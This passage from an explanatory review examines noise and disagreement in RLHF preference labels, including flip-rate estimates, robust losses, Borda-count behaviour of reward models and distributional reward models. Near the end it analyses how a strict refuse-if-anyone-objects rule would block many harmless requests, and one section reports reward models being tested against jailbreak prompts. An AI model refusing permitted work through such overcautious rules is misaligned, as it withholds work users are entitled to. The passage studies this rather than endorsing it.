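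The way Pan and colleagues prepared the data may explain the high figures. They list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, about twice the 161,000 comparisons in Anthropic's training set, so they seem to have split each comparison into two separate responses, one labelled good and one bad. But a rejected response may still be good, and a model given only that response has no way to compare it with the preferred one. Its predictions will often be little better than chance, and the program will flag many correct labels.

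The low figures are no more reliable as estimates of annotator error. If errors are independent, agreement on safety in Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF study implies a flip rate of about 21%. But the program flagged only 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the same line of work. It may have checked an easier label there, such as the severity of harm in a single response.

Methods that estimate label errors during training have similar limits. The method of Cho and colleagues splits each pair's weight among treating the label as correct, treating it as flipped, and treating the pair as a tie. When the researchers flipped 5% of labels, the average weight on "flipped" was 26.5%, and when they flipped 30%, it was 47.0%. The weight tracked the increase in flipped labels fairly well but greatly overestimated their share. Cho and colleagues warn that these weights are not an audit of the dataset.

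### Where "20 to 40%" comes from

Wang and colleagues write that 20% to 40% of preference pairs in real datasets are usually noisy, citing Gao and colleagues, who base the range on a table of earlier results. The only figure for human annotators in that table is 19% to 37%, from the MT-Bench study. These two numbers are 100% minus the study's agreement rates, which were 81% excluding ties and 63% including them.

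The figures that Gao and colleagues cite measure how often two people disagreed. If errors are independent, 81% agreement implies that each person was wrong only about 11% of the time. Gao and colleagues attribute the figures to crowdworkers, but the MT-Bench study classed its annotators as experts.

The rest of the table shows how often models disagreed with people. The range for Llama 2, for example, is 35.5% to 36.8%, which is 100% minus the accuracy of Meta's two reward models. Human labels are assumed to be correct in those figures, but are assumed to be the source of error in the MT-Bench figures.

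Two further results suggest that much of this disagreement is not error. When MT-Bench annotators disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. The annotators called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared website users' votes with experts' judgments. Users agreed with experts 72% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time in one set of comparisons and 89.8% in another. The paper attributes most of the experts' disagreement to prompts with no correct answer. Users agreed with experts 5 to 10 points less often than experts agreed with each other, and the paper attributes only that gap to user mistakes.

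### Random flips and real disagreement

A random flip is as likely to hit an obvious choice as a close one, whereas people disagree mostly about close pairs. In their *PORT* study, Zhu and colleagues used a reward model to check 128 pairs from Anthropic's data. The reward model's choice matched the original label on 82.8% of the pairs that their starting model separated clearly, but on only 59.4% of the others.

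The Bradley–Terry model already allows for this kind of disagreement, because it predicts that choices will be split between responses with similar scores. In one of their methods for adding noise, Gao and colleagues divided the score gaps by an adjustable number and drew labels from the resulting Bradley–Terry probabilities. Their settings imply that with the gaps unchanged, the lower-scoring response would win about 21% of the time for summaries and 29% for chat replies. If their scores are on the right scale, "noise" in the 20–40% range can therefore arise without careless mistakes, because people are choosing between similar responses.

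In Gao and colleagues' experiments, noise concentrated on close pairs lowered win rates about as much as random flips at the same overall rate. Dropping close pairs helped when the errors were concentrated on them, but it did not help with random flips, whose rate it left unchanged. The researchers identified close pairs with the same reward model that defined the right answers, and no developer has such a model. Zhu and colleagues found that robust methods were less effective when noise fell mainly on close pairs. At a noise level of 40%, their own method won 65.9% of comparisons under random flips and 62.5% under concentrated noise, while Dr.DPO won 61.8% and 58.5%.

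Robust losses can also do harm when the disagreement is real. Suppose 73% of annotators sincerely prefer A. With the ordinary loss, a reward model learns that 73% prefer A. If the developer assumes that 20% of labels are flipped, the corrected loss raises this to 88%. If they assume 30%, the corrected loss treats the whole minority as error, and the model learns that everyone prefers A. Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method still finds the right answer when a developer overestimates the noise, but their proof assumes that one response in every pair is certainly better.

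## Filtering, averaging or modelling disagreement in training

A loss that corrects for random flips treats every minority vote as a mistake. A developer who thinks some of those votes are sincere can instead leave out comparisons on which annotators disagree, weight comparisons by strength of preference, pool all the labels and let training average them, or train a reward model that predicts the disagreement. These options can produce different assistants from the same labels.

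### Leaving out divided comparisons

Comparisons that annotators agree on seem the safest to train on. Zhang and colleagues note that HelpSteer2 originally excluded pairs with high disagreement, which left about 10,000 of the 12,000.

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this kind of filtering on OpenAI's summarisation data, using only comparisons that several people had labelled. In one comparison, 22 annotators split evenly between two sensible summaries of a post about a road trip. In another, all 22 rejected a garbled summary of a post about dating a married man.

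The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a mixture of agreement levels, and one sampled at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set. On 1,267 randomly drawn test comparisons, the model trained on the mixture was the most accurate and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The table shows how well each model's scores correlated with experts' ratings of news summaries, and the last column gives the average of the four correlations.

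| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Gooding and Mansoor then used each reward model to train a small summariser. They scored its output with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. The mixture gave the highest scores on all three versions of ROUGE, while the high-agreement set produced no improvement on two of them.

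Their explanation is that people agree most when one summary is obviously bad. A reward model can learn to reject a garbled summary from its grammar alone, so it learns little from such comparisons about choosing between two competent summaries. They suggest generating the easy comparisons automatically and saving annotators for the hard ones.

Training only on divided comparisons did worst in nearly every test, which is strong evidence against it. The evidence against training only on agreed comparisons is weaker. ROUGE is a poor stand-in for human preference, and in the same study its three versions correlated at only 0.07 to 0.25 with experts' ratings of coherence. Averaged over the four qualities, the mixture did no better than the high-agreement set, and the random sample beat both. The random sample had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixture, so the differences between their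 results are probably noise. This evidence gives developers little reason to filter for agreement or to engineer a particular mixture.

### Asking for larger gaps on stronger preferences

Meta kept the close comparisons for Llama 2 but asked less of them. It subtracted a margin m from the score gap in the usual loss:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

Meta tested two sets of values for the margin m, the required gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The larger set used 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better/unsure". The smaller set used a third of these values. If the chosen response already leads by two points, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of 0.12. With a margin of 3, the magnitude is 0.73, because the lead is still smaller than the required gap.

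Adding a margin improved accuracy only slightly. The helpfulness reward model predicted 62.5% of annotators' choices without a margin, 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. Most of the gain was on "significantly better" pairs, where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the small margin and 80.7% with the large one. The large margin slightly reduced accuracy on "unsure" pairs. It also pushed scores towards two extremes, which Meta thought could affect later reinforcement learning.

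The margin depends on how strongly one annotator felt, not on how many people would agree. If 73% of annotators find A significantly better and 27% find B significantly better, the ordinary loss gives A a lead of about one point, which matches the 73%. With a margin of 3, the loss is lowest at a lead of about 3.5 points, which would normally mean that 97% prefer A. The margin can therefore make a reward model most overconfident where people disagree most strongly.

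### Pooling every label

Reward models usually give each response a single score and are trained either on the majority vote or on each label as a separate example. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches by training reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and testing them on 500 pairs from each of their two datasets.

A model trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings scored the two responses in a pair almost as far apart when annotators strongly disagreed as when they agreed. The average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better response and 1.22 when their preferences diverged. When annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, much larger than the 0.86 on pairs that most annotators considered tied.

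Training on every label made the models less confident overall. For a Bradley–Terry model on MultiPref, the average probability of the favoured response fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. Zhang and colleagues found that the models still treated divided pairs much like agreed ones.

In theory, training on every label should work better than this, because the loss for a pair is lowest when the model's predicted probability matches the actual split among annotators. But for a new pair, the model must predict from the text whether people would disagree, and a single score per response cannot represent that prediction. Two responses can have equal scores because people have no preference between them, or because half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

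A reward model can be right to favour one response even when annotators disagree. If three annotators chose A and one chose B, for example, it should favour A. The problem arises when the model does not distinguish this pair from one on which all four agreed.

### Whose preferences win when labels are pooled

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell worked out which response a standard reward model ranks highest when people differ in ways not recorded in the model's input. They call these differences hidden context, which includes the annotator's identity, their mood, and the instructions they were following.

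The model provably ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons a response wins, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

The reason is that at the lowest loss, the upward and downward pushes on each response's score cancel. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, this means that for every response A,

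the sum over alternatives X of σ(r_A − r_X) = the sum over X of P(A preferred to X).

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A, and the right side is the number A actually gets. If A won more often than B but its score was no higher, the model would predict no more wins for A than for B, and the equation could not hold for both. So the response with more wins must have the higher score.

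This can differ from the average benefit to users. The table gives the utility of three responses for three groups of people, using numbers from the paper's proof.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

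Response A has more than twice the average utility of B, and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative. But B beats C 90% of the time, while A does so only 60% of the time, so B has the higher Borda count. The equations give scores of about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. The reward model would predict that 46% of people prefer A to B, when the true figure is 60%, and training would steer the assistant towards B.

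The departure can matter more when a minority has a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers utility by one point for 80% of users and raises it by twenty points for the other 20%, average utility rises by 3.2 points, but the response that mentions the grant still loses four comparisons in five.

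No method of fitting scores to comparisons can recover average utility in general. The average effect of choosing one response over another is positive if half of users gain three points and half lose one, but negative if half gain one and half lose three. Both cases produce a 50–50 split, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish them. The Borda count matches average utility when the unseen differences are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response, as they might if people were merely imprecise.

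The Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight than average utility does, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be safer than letting the most intense minority dominate. But it also rewards strategic voting. If the 60% who favour A falsely reported that they liked B least, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and A would win.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

A distributional reward model is designed to keep the information that a single score loses. In the mean-and-variance version, it gives each response an average score μ and a spread σ, which describes how much people's scores for that response would vary. (This σ is a number, unlike the logistic function above.) Siththaranjan and colleagues treat one person's scores for A and B as independent draws from two bell curves, so the probability that this person prefers A is

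Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. With a two-point lead and spreads of 1, 92% of people prefer A. With spreads of 3, only 68% do.

This version learns only from which response won each comparison. That makes the spread hard to estimate, because doubling every spread and every gap between scores would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the training to use ties and strength of preference as well.

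Their model predicts a mean score μ and standard deviation σ for each response, then computes a normal distribution for the difference in score, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The formula includes the correlation ρ because someone who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. During training, the researchers set ρ in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

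Fixed cut-offs divide this curve into regions, one for each label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything larger is a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs with a minus sign apply to B. The area of each region is the predicted share of annotators who would give that label, and training brings these shares closer to the actual ones. The example below shows two pairs with equal average scores.

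| Predicted label | Spread of the difference 0.5 | Spread of the difference 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0.1% | 23% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| Tie | 68% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| B significantly better | 0.1% | 23% |

A Bradley–Terry model would give A a 50% chance in both cases.

After training, the response with the higher μ counts as the preferred one. To detect divided pairs, the researchers subtract a multiple of the two spreads from the gap between the means and treat a low result as a sign of division. They measure detection by the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair is rated more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

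| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier training | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Predicted shares of each rating | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

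The new model matched the accuracy of the best Bradley–Terry model and detected divided pairs much better, but its detection result of 0.615 is still weak. If the detection scores for divided and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the divided pairs would also flag about a third of the agreed ones.

The comparison also overstates the new model's advantage on MultiPref. A result below 0.5 means the rule works better in reverse, and Nemotron, a large existing reward model, scored 0.400. Treating its wide gaps as a sign of disagreement would therefore give 0.600, almost as good as the new method. A wide gap may mean two responses are very different, which gives people more to disagree about. The advantage on HelpSteer2 is more convincing, because reversing the rule there would bring no single-score model above 0.52.

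*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that assigns a probability to each rating on a scale, so it can represent two opposed camps as two peaks, which a bell curve cannot. The method improved accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by 2.9% to 7.4%, but this doesn't show that the predicted peaks correspond to real camps. When each comparison has only one label, training pushes the chosen response towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom, so the model spreads probability across ratings only where labels on similar responses conflict.

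### Using the spread to be cautious

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a use for the predicted spread on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data under the opposite question so that a model could not infer the question from the prompt. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around an assistant's safety training.

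| Reward model and scoring rule | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both, by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, both, by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible scores, both, by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
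| Ten possible scores, both, by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring a response by its 1st percentile means judging it from nearly the least favourable point of view. Instructions for cutting down a stop sign score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so their scores are widely spread and their 1st percentile is low. The benefit came from this cautious scoring, since the distributional models did slightly worse than the ordinary one when responses were scored by their averages instead.

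These results come from reward models choosing between two given responses, not from assistants trained with those models. The two questions behind the labels were also known here, and a developer who records which question each annotator answered can train a separate model for each, as Dai and colleagues did. The method behind these results is more useful when nobody has recorded the source of the disagreement. However, it penalises any response that divides people, even if they disagree only because of its length.

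### Rater groups and aggregation in a trained assistant

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured how several of these choices change an assistant's behaviour. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Most responses had about three raters. The researchers then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

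Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating to the same response. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings rather than Black participants' raised it by 0.046. People within each group disagreed a great deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity of 0.33 to 0.44.

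These results show that the choice of annotators affects the assistant, but they don't show that training on one group's ratings produces a better assistant. GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness. If Black participants' idea of emotional awareness differed from the one reflected in those scores, a model that learned the participants' idea well would have received a lower score.

The method of handling disagreement had larger effects. All the models in this comparison were trained on the toxicity ratings, and the table shows their average change in toxicity relative to the untrained versions.

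| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each response | −0.229 |
| Most common rating, ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One person's rating of each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority votes suppress minority perspectives. The amount of data explains part of the pattern. The dataset had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, and people disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so keeping only the unanimous ones would have left about 260.

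Noise could explain why averages beat majority votes. Both give one rating per response, so the difference isn't due to the amount of data. When three people use a five-point scale, they often choose three different ratings, and the "majority" is then a random pick. This would explain why majority votes did hardly better than a single person's rating. An average uses all three ratings and cancels some of their errors, so it would do better even if every disagreement were a mistake. The experiment is a good argument against majority votes on fine scales and against keeping only unanimous items, but it is much weaker evidence that the minority ratings expressed values worth learning.

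### Optimising for the worst-off group

Averages and Borda counts both allow a large group to outweigh a small one. MaxMin-RLHF, which Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) discuss in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, instead optimises for the group that the assistant serves worst. If r_g(y) is the reward that group g gives response y, the aim is to maximise

the minimum over groups g of the average of r_g(y).

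In the example with three responses, A gives its least satisfied group a utility of 0, B gives 1 and C gives 2. This rule therefore chooses C, which has the lowest average utility and Borda count. The same preferences lead to A, B or C depending on the rule for combining them.

The argument for the worst-off rule is that it prevents anyone from getting a very bad result merely because they belong to a small group. In this example, however, it lowers average utility from 6 to 2. The developer also has to identify the groups and put their rewards on a common scale, although a reward of 2 in one group may not be equivalent to a 2 in another. A small group that labels carelessly, or objects to almost everything, could determine the behaviour of the whole assistant.

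### What should disagreement be used for?

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that established methods of task design can minimise noise, and that developers should use the disagreement that remains to train and test models. Reducing noise this way seems reasonable, since disagreement caused by an ambiguous question benefits no user. But it is hard to know when to stop, because clarifying a safety policy means choosing whose view it follows, as Oesterling and colleagues pointed out. A developer may therefore overrule some annotators while believing that they have only improved the task design.

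The argument for keeping disagreement in the data is that discarded labels cannot inform later decisions. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, the third response won only 14 of 107 prompts when one winner was picked for each, but a majority had accepted it on 73. Zhang and colleagues used their predictions of which prompts would be divisive to find unsuitable test items in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges assistants' answers. Of the 50 prompts predicted to be most divisive, 21 involved disagreement about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge favoured the compliant response every time. A developer could remove such prompts so that the benchmark does not penalise a defensible refusal.

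But the spread a reward model learns from labels reflects carelessness and misreadings as well as real disagreement. A model that predicts a wide spread may only have learned that annotators find a subject confusing.

Xu and colleagues go further and argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement as an end in itself. They reason that language models now influence the decisions and political beliefs of very many people, whose values deserve representation whether or not this improves a model's performance. Unlike the previous argument, this one still applies when disagreement stops being useful to the developer. They recommend recruiting annotators to reflect the target population, publishing each person's labels, and collecting ratings as well as comparisons.

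They concede that this costs more and that legitimate variation is still hard to separate from error. They may underestimate that difficulty. They cite Zhang and colleagues as showing that annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of disagreements, but that study counted mistakes in the responses, not mistakes by annotators. Valuing disagreement for its own sake requires knowing which disagreement is sincere, and few datasets contain the repeated labels that would show this.

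A deployed assistant must also choose how to respond when a user asks a disputed question. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions. An assistant can similarly explain both sides of a political dispute, give both dates for Malaysia's independence, or ask what the user meant. This works less well for a request for dangerous instructions, because the assistant must still either supply them or refuse, even if it explains the case for the other choice.

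For such cases, a developer can write a rule for annotators to follow and count labels that depart from it as errors. A written rule treats similar requests alike, and outsiders can read it, criticise it and hold the developer responsible for it. Zhang and colleagues treat consistent policies as a legitimate response to disagreement, such as having an assistant refuse if anyone thinks complying is unsafe. Taken literally, that rule's results depend heavily on how many people the developer asks. If each annotator independently has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless request, the rule will block about 8% of harmless requests with four annotators and 87% with a hundred.

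Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles let a small group of developers impose a narrow set of values. Those values can differ greatly from other people's judgment, as the judgments of Google's experts did from those of the majority of annotators in DICES. A developer that treats those annotators as wrong also loses the evidence that its principles may be too strict. It can avoid this by training on the principles and keeping the original labels to review them against.

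Developers who use distributional reward models still need a rule for choosing between responses. Suppose answering a request has an average score of 2 with a spread of 1.5, and refusing has an average of 1 with a spread of 0.5. An assistant that maximises the average will answer, while one that maximises any percentile below about the 16th will refuse, and the developer has to choose the percentile.
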